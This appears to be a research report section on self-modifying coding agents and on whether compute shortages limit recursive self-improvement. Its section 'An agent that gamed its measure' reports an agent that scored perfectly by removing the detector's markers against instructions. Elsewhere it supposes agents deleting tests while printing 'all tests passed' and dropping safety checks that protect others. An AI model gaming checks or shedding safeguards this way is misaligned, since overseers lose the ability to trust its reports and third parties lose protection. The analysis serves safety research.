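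Engineers are unlikely to get close to Landauer's bound with ordinary chips, because charging the wires between transistors takes energy and a working transistor needs a safety margin above the bound to store a bit reliably. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS could become about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, though the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts recent efficiency gains in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

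For now, the cost of chips is usually a tighter limit than the physics of energy. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At those prices, a buyer should care far more about getting more work out of each chip-hour than about saving energy. An industry-wide shortage of electricity could reverse this.

A computer that never erased anything could avoid Landauer's bound. Landauer thought this was impractical because records of every step would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett proposed running each calculation forwards, saving the answer, and then reversing the calculation to clear the intermediate steps without erasing them. This takes twice as long, although Bennett later found a way to save much of the time by using slightly more memory.

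Even such reversible computers give off more heat when they run faster. If the heat per calculation is proportional to speed, twice as many chips running at half speed can do the same work with half the heat. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, found that using more processors can also save energy in ordinary, irreversible computing. Reaching Landauer's bound exactly would take infinitely long, but a computer that divides its work among many processors can stay close to it even on large problems, while one that works step by step can't.

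Switching to many slow, reversible chips would make sense for a system with plenty of chips and little energy, but not for one with few chips and plenty of energy. Reversible chips are also still at an early stage. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Vaire Computing, co-founded by the researcher Hannah Earley, was trying to make a commercial one.

### Does scarcity remove safety checks?

Safety checks also use compute. Suppose a check adds 0.1 chip-hours to each of the baseline agent's tasks. With 1,000 chip-hours, the agent can then attempt 909 tasks instead of 1,000, and its successes fall from 600 to 545. To make up for this, the check would have to raise the success rate from 60% to 66%. With unlimited compute, the check wouldn't reduce the agent's output.

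But scarcity can also be a reason to keep a check. If one task in 1,000 would otherwise cause damage that takes the owner 200 chip-hours to repair, the check saves an average of 0.2 chip-hours per task, twice the 0.1 it uses. If the damage falls on someone else and the owner doesn't have to pay for it, the check saves the owner nothing. When resources are scarce, checks that protect other people should therefore be more likely to be removed than checks that protect the agent's owner.

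A biological model gives a similar result. In *How public can public goods be?*, one strain of microbes produces a resource that a competing strain can also use. As long as the producer keeps making the resource, it wins if it gains more from the share of the benefit it keeps than it loses by making the resource. Liability rules could similarly affect whether a safety check lasts, by making the owner pay for harm the check would have prevented. The model is about microbes, so it provides no evidence on what AI developers or agents do.

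Testing adds to the danger because it reveals savings sooner than failures. An agent that removes the check can see the saving within a few dozen tasks, but it would need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure that the check would have prevented. If it decides after 100 tasks, there is a 90% chance that it will have seen no such failure, and the check will look unnecessary.

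*Technology will destroy human nature* uses Spiegelman's RNA to suggest that AI systems that don't have to respect human life and property might defeat those that protect people, just as the stripped-down RNA displaced the original. The experiment shows that selection can remove a complicated function very quickly. But the RNA lost its coat genes because Mills and colleagues never required it to infect a cell. If they had passed each sample through living bacteria before the next transfer, RNA that couldn't infect them would have left no descendants.

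People could make safety checks necessary in a similar way, by giving compute only to agents that pass them. An agent that dropped the checks would then lose its compute, just as the RNA couldn't spread without the sequence that the replicase recognises. But the RNA kept little beyond what copying required, and an agent might likewise keep only the part of a check that people look at. For example, it might delete most of its tests and still print "all tests passed". To prevent this, people would have to plant known faults and see whether the check catches them, which uses more compute.

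No published experiment seems to test directly whether scarce resources cause AI systems to lose safety checks. Researchers could give copies of the same self-modifying agent either a tight or a generous budget and record which checks survive in each group. They would also need to vary whether failures harm the agent itself or someone else. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether an agent dropped a check because compute was scarce or because the check protected someone else.

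## Which changes have self-modifying agents kept so far?

Several research groups have let coding agents rewrite their own code and recorded which changes survived. Most of the other systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine or are compared with it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) and named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber showed in *Goedel Machines* that such rewrites are optimal, within the limits on what a formal system can prove. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead, because nobody can prove that a change such as a new search tool will help an agent built on a language model. Whether it helps depends on how the model uses it.

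### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each run starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program (the scaffold) with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. The model's weights never change, so every edit changes the scaffold. An archive stores this first agent and later its descendants.

A cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Each agent's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

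weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + children),

where the score is the share of test tasks the agent solved, and only children that can still edit code count. For an archive of three agents, the formula gives:

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| Q | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| R | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

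Q is the likeliest parent although P scores higher, because P has already had four children. Even R has some chance.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, proposes one general improvement, and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two agents so far attempts more, for a total of 200.

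The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, and discards the rest. About half of the 80 children in the SWE-bench run passed this check. Scores matter mainly when the system chooses the next parent. People wrote the rules for the archive, the choice of parents and the tests, and no agent could edit them.

### How much came from self-modification?

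After 80 children, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score there rose from 14% to 38% on a subset of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Some shrinkage is normal, because the top score on 50 tasks is usually due partly to luck. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

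Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| First agent makes every edit, with an archive | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder. In the full run, two agents in the lineage that led to the best agent scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage.

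Self-modification accounted for less than half of the system's gains on SWE-bench and Polyglot. When the first agent made all the edits and never got better at making them, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 and 10 points.

Even these points may be an overestimate, since the versions ran for the same number of cycles on different budgets. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the runs with no archive or a fixed editor cost about $10,000 each. With another $12,000, the fixed editor could have produced more than twice as many children. But its gains had already tapered off, so more children might not have helped much.

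SWE-bench has also lost much of its credibility. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version in which people had checked that the tasks were solvable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), which rates the benchmark as flawed, reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Memorised answers alone can't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first agent and the best one used the same model. But a better scaffold might help a model use answers it has memorised, so the rise doesn't measure coding skill alone.

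### The edits that lasted

The edits behind the best agents were mostly things a human engineer might have suggested. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting whole files. One version of the editing tool would not replace text that appeared more than once in the file, which prevented accidental changes elsewhere. Many later agents descended from the one that introduced this version.

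Other edits changed the agent's workflow. One made the agent check its answer and try again if it had changed nothing or had changed only the test files. Later agents attempted a task several times, took earlier attempts into account, and used a language model to pick the best attempt.

Making several attempts at a task uses more compute than making one, but the method for choosing parents didn't account for this. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents generally cost more to run than the first agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Like change X, which doubled the chip-hours per task and raised the success rate by three points, some of these edits might not have survived if agents had been scored on successes per dollar.

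The edits transferred unevenly to other models and tasks:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, then tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, then run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
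| Evolved on Polyglot, then run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench clearly learned something general. Zhang and colleagues say the same about the agent evolved on Polyglot, but that agent gained only slightly more than one point with Claude models. Its edits may have mainly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the small OpenAI model it used for the exercises during evolution.

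### An agent that gamed its measure

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix a fault in its own model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was working from a very long text, it sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests that had never run.

To detect this, the researchers had the program add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, half for not imitating calls and half for using real tools throughout.

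Over 150 cycles, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two edits by removing the markers that the detector looked for in the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

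This resembles the agent that deletes its tests and still prints "all tests passed". The dishonest fix also needed fewer edits than the honest one, and selection by score alone would have favored it. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by reading the edit. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

### Scoring a lineage instead of an agent

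The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For every agent in a finished run, they compared the score the system had used to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

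Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimates an agent's promise from the results of its whole lineage:

estimate = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants ÷ tests they attempted.

For example, agent M might do better than agent N on its own tests but have weaker descendants:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Own score | Lineage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
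| M | 30 of 60 | 40 of 120 | 50% | 39% |
| N | 24 of 60 | 63 of 120 | 40% | 48% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour M if both had the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour N. To avoid relying too much on thin evidence, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random value for each agent from the range that fits that agent's results so far, rather than simply picking the highest estimate. The agent with the highest value becomes the parent. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen.

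The lineage estimate correlated with the descendants' best score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results were given more weight. When every agent counted equally, the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The comparison excluded the descendants most directly involved in the best score, because the estimate would otherwise have included part of the result it was being compared with.

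This measure resembles Harris's lineage exponent, which describes how fast a lineage's compute grows in the long run. Wang and colleagues instead look for the best single agent they can find before a budget runs out. They prove that a system that knew how promising every lineage really was could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, if only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use none of the budget. An agent working in the world wouldn't meet these conditions, because its mistakes may be permanent.

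The Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses fewer tests. After each task, it either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one, rather than giving every new agent a fixed set of tests. An agent that keeps failing soon stops being tested. The rule lets the number of agents grow roughly as the number of tests to the power of 0.6, to about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

Wang and colleagues compared three systems, giving each the same first agent and a limit of 800 tests. In the third, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the best agent so far makes the next edit, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes.

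| System | Accuracy on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Processor-hours | Accuracy on Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in time is much more convincing than the gain in accuracy. On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the CPU time on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot, partly because it can edit and test many agents at once. But CPU time doesn't include the compute that the language models used.

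In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of the tasks it hadn't seen during the run from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. When Wang and colleagues replaced its model, GPT-5-mini, with the larger GPT-5, it solved 57% of the full SWE-bench Lite, about the same as the best human-designed agent with officially checked results.

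### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step for choosing what an agent should improve next. This step suits coding, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry would not improve an agent's ability to change its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both the task agent and itself. The researchers kept the archive. They also still controlled the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents.

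On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It also worked outside coding. In one task, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the typical score over five runs rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise from 0% exaggerates the gain. Random guessing would score 50%, and a human-written reviewer program scored 63%. When the meta agent was frozen in its original form, the typical score stayed at 0%.

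Some of the lasting edits helped with later editing. Hyperagents wrote themselves a tracker that recorded every generation's score and showed whether recent changes had helped. They also built a memory for explanations and plans. In one entry, they noted that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, while generation 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining the two. In another, they recorded that a later correction had gone too far, so that the agent accepted 94% of papers.

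To find out whether these habits were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved hyperagents trained on paper review and robotics to a new job, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce 50 new task agents. The typical gain in accuracy depended on which part they had carried over:

| Carried over from the earlier run | Gain after 50 new agents |
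|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The ability to make useful edits therefore transferred almost independently of the ability to do the original tasks. Part of the gain again came from learning the right answer format, because every version started at or near 0%. The advantage also shrank when the system could keep editing its meta agent. After 200 cycles, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Inherited editing skills clearly gave the system a faster start, but there is little evidence that they led to a higher final score. The researchers say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

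### Sharing changes across lineages

In the systems described so far, a useful tool normally passes only from parent to child. If it appears in a lineage that later dies out, another lineage has to reinvent it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from other lineages as well.

The system chooses two parents at a time, based on each agent's score multiplied by the square root of a measure of how different its successes are from those of similar agents. Both parents then receive a shared record of their past edits, one failed task attempt from each, and the results. Each parent uses this record to edit its own code, producing one child.

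Weng and colleagues compared this group system with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. The group system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, with its separate lineages, scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Each method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Both switched to a stronger Claude model partway through, so self-modification doesn't explain all of the rise from 20% to 71% on SWE-bench, but the switch affected both methods equally.

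Weng and colleagues identified nine important changes to the agents' tools in the SWE-bench runs. The best agent in the group system had eight of them, and five of those came from different parents. The best agent from the separate lineages had only five of the nine. The other four also appeared in its run, but in branches that never passed them on to it.

Harris's model leaves out this kind of mixing, which made a large difference in this experiment. The result also supports Müller and colleagues' point that tangled lines of descent can speed up adaptation. A trick for deceiving a detector could spread between lineages in the same way.

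Sharing also helped with repairs. When Weng and colleagues put a bug into an agent's code and paired it with a working agent, the pair needed an average of 1.4 cycles to fix it, compared with 5 for a faulty agent on its own. The test had only five trials, and the result is unsurprising because the faulty agent had a working one to learn from, but it suggests one practical use for keeping independent versions.

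The evolved agent beat the first agent with every GPT and Claude model that Weng and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the changes that lasted, which mainly concerned tools and the order of work and didn't depend on wording suited to a particular model.

### Searches that reward efficiency

All these systems selected agents mainly for accuracy. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can select for efficiency instead. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and high-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve doesn't edit its own scaffold, but some of the programs it improves run the computers on which Google trains its models.

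One of these programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, any processors still free go unused. Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program for the heaviest calculations, that is used to train Gemini, Google's main family of models. The kernel became 23% faster on average, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the kernel accounts for about a twentieth of that time.

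Google could use these changes directly because they saved compute without making the results worse. They also come closer to recursive self-improvement than their size suggests, since AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini models and helped reduce the compute needed to train them. But the gain from each change of this kind is limited. Even a kernel that took no time would save only about 5% of the training time.

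Anthropic uses a similar measure to test its models. It provides working code that trains a small language model and asks the model being tested to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic reported an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The faster code is only a test answer and doesn't become part of the next Claude. A small training program may also contain much more waste than the code for Anthropic's main models, which engineers have already optimised.

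| System | What selection or scoring rewarded | Did running cost count? | What persisted | Did it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding accuracy and having few children | No, apart from time limits | Precise editing tools, repeated attempts, checks on answers | Well from SWE-bench, weakly from Polyglot |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Coding accuracy of the lineage | No, though the search used less processor time | Changes to the agent's code | Yes, to unseen tasks and a larger model |
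| Hyperagents | Accuracy or performance on several kinds of task, and having few children | No, apart from time limits | Score tracking, memory, checklists | Yes, editing skills helped with mathematics grading |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Coding accuracy and unusual successes | No | Tools and working methods from many lineages | Yes, to other GPT and Claude models |
| AlphaEvolve (efficiency tasks) | Compute saved, with correct results | Yes | A scheduling rule and faster kernels | Each program was for one specific use |
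| Anthropic's speed-up task | Speed of training code | Yes | Nothing, because it is a test | Not part of the test |

The results fit the earlier argument about budgets. Expensive changes, such as making repeated attempts, could last when the score ignored cost. When the score rewarded saving compute, even savings of less than 1% were worth keeping. But the systems also differed in their models, tasks and methods, so comparing them can't show how much of the contrast is due to the score. A direct test would run the Darwin Gödel Machine twice, once selecting for the number of tasks solved and once for tasks solved per dollar.

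### Drives and long-run evolution

None of these experiments tests whether an AI would choose to improve itself, as Omohundro predicted. The Darwin Gödel Machine assigns each self-edit to the agent as a coding task, and a hyperagent's first instruction is to modify any part of its code. Researchers could test the prediction by giving an agent a long series of ordinary tasks and permission to edit its own scaffold, without suggesting that it do so. If the agent spent time on improvements that helped only with later tasks, that would be some evidence for the prediction. The evidence would be stronger if the agent did this less often when it had few tasks left.

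The runs were also far too short to show where self-modification leads. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 children in a branching tree, so even its longest lineage had fewer than 80 generations. Researchers had to follow Lenski's bacteria for tens of thousands of generations before they could tell whether improvement was continuing or levelling off. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Software can change much more per generation than bacteria can, but that makes it harder to predict later progress from early results.

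The benchmarks also measured only a few traits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits and found no harmful behaviour in the main experiments. This is reassuring about those agents, which ran in sealed environments with strict time limits. But a tendency to resist correction would have had little effect on a coding score, so selection would have neither favoured nor removed it. Because people controlled which agents had children, an agent also couldn't gain descendants by acquiring its own compute.

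Even the edits that survived a whole run may not last much longer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that newer models already need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. A tool that compensates for a model's weakness can win every comparison during a two-week run, then become useless when the next model lacks that weakness. The researchers expect some additions, such as external memory and several agents working in parallel, to remain valuable for harder work because a model can't provide these by itself.

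## Can a shortage of compute or power hold back self-improvement as a whole?

The coding agents in these experiments edited only their scaffolds. To improve the models themselves, researchers have to test new training methods on large numbers of chips, and AI systems that take over this research will need chips too. Without enough chips, self-improvement might slow down however capable the systems become.

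In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses the intelligence it already has to improve itself. Roman Yampolskiy examined limits on computation that might stop this process in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). The current dispute is narrower and concerns whether more research labour can make up for a lack of compute for experiments.

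### When extra researchers stop helping

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another. If research labour (L) and compute for experiments (K) have equal weights, then

research output = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is higher when the inputs replace each other more easily. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose compute stays at 1 while AI systems add more and more research labour:

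| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.9 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 512 | None | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, even with infinitely many researchers. Any value below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it might not matter for a long time.

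Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into a model of self-improvement. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further:

speed of improvement = constant × A^φ × (research output)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms. The exponent φ (phi) is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, and below 1 if they get harder. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because researchers can get in each other's way. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, for example with φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so growth becomes explosive only when φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could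 then have caused explosive growth without help from AI.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute halves, σ is 2 if a company then uses four times as much compute per employee, and 0.5 if it uses 1.4 times as much. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

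Measuring compute in the usual way, by the number of operations, gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace compute. A second measure, the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models that a company could run, gave −0.10. Models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

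The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate reveals little about what happens when that number changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

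The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, the elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe this as a similar result, although it is on the other side of their model's threshold of 1. It is only about one standard error below 1, and with equal weights it would still allow research output to grow about 325-fold.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

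In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI progress could accelerate sharply without any additional chips. They accept that experiments take a lot of compute and that training a new model takes months, but they think AI researchers could find ways around both problems. For example, better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

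Whether a better algorithm eases a compute shortage depends on what a company does with the savings. Suppose a full training run takes 1,000 chip-days, a useful experiment must be a tenth of that size, and the company has 1,000 chip-days for experiments, so it can run ten. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train the same model, each experiment takes 50 chip-days and the company can run 20. But if the company uses the algorithm to train a more capable model with the same 1,000 chip-days, each experiment still takes 100 and the company can still run only ten.

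Learning more from smaller experiments would help in either case. If a hundredth of the full size were enough, the company could run 100 experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could improve this. They call the evidence on the compute bottleneck mixed. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

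Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast progress could accelerate if compute were no obstacle. The result depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values from these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

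If r were lower, at 0.8 for example, each doubling could take 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years. The 90% uncertainty range for r includes values below 1 in two of the three areas. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on more chips. If so, r would be lower than the historical estimates when the supply of chips is fixed.

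### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff, chips and other outside resources. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Among past models, doubling training compute raised the index by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises it by the same amount.

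According to one set of rough estimates, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if research effort grows as fast as efficiency does, so each doubling of efficiency must make models capable enough to double research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling requires research effort to grow by about 15% per point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. If that were correct, research productivity would have risen by about 9% per point, and doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times. If Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up were correct instead, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

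Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably can't sustain an acceleration yet, but they think it is getting stronger and could soon do so. Progress can be fast in the meantime because companies keep adding chips.

In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors spent an estimated $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that running an agent for longer doesn't replace human researchers.

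AI researchers also need chips themselves, which complicates the idea of replacing compute with labour. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and each unit can either run experiments or supply one unit of AI labour. With equal weights, the best split is 50 and 50. If new software makes the AI researchers ten times as efficient, the best split depends on the elasticity:

| | Compute for experiments | Compute for AI researchers | Research output |
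|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After it, at σ = 0.5 | 76 | 24 | 115 |
| After it, at σ = 2 | 9 | 91 | 275 |

When AI researchers become more efficient, a company should use the gain to free up chips for experiments if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, or to run many more researchers if it is a good one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth doesn't establish that labour is a good substitute, because models had also become much more useful for research, which would raise the share from almost nothing in either case.

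*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI can replace human research labour. By design, the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it doesn't resolve this part of the dispute.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect may also be wrong. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where this gain came from. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same standard. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

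Much of the rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with compute. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, these results imply a 352-fold gain from switching to an early form of Transformer.

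Another 3.7-fold gain came from Chinchilla scaling, which uses more of a growing budget for training text and less for a bigger model. Other changes added a factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two main changes account for 88% of the total. The figures are uncertain because the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters and the results were extrapolated to vastly larger budgets.

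A system that can afford only small tests might reject such a change. Suppose one modification makes training 1.5 times as efficient at any size. Another is slightly harmful at first, but its benefit grows with compute:

| Compute relative to the smallest test | Efficiency with the first change | Efficiency with the second change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
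| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 12.7 |

After the smallest test, the system would keep the first change and discard the second. Another test with ten times the compute would show that the second was improving, but running both tests takes 11 times as much compute as running the smallest alone. A system that will never have much compute is better off without the second change, but discarding it becomes a mistake if the system later gets much more compute and has kept no record of the change.

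Some important changes, such as the Transformer, already improve results in small experiments. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight processors. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looked at 36 innovations in how developers trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms.

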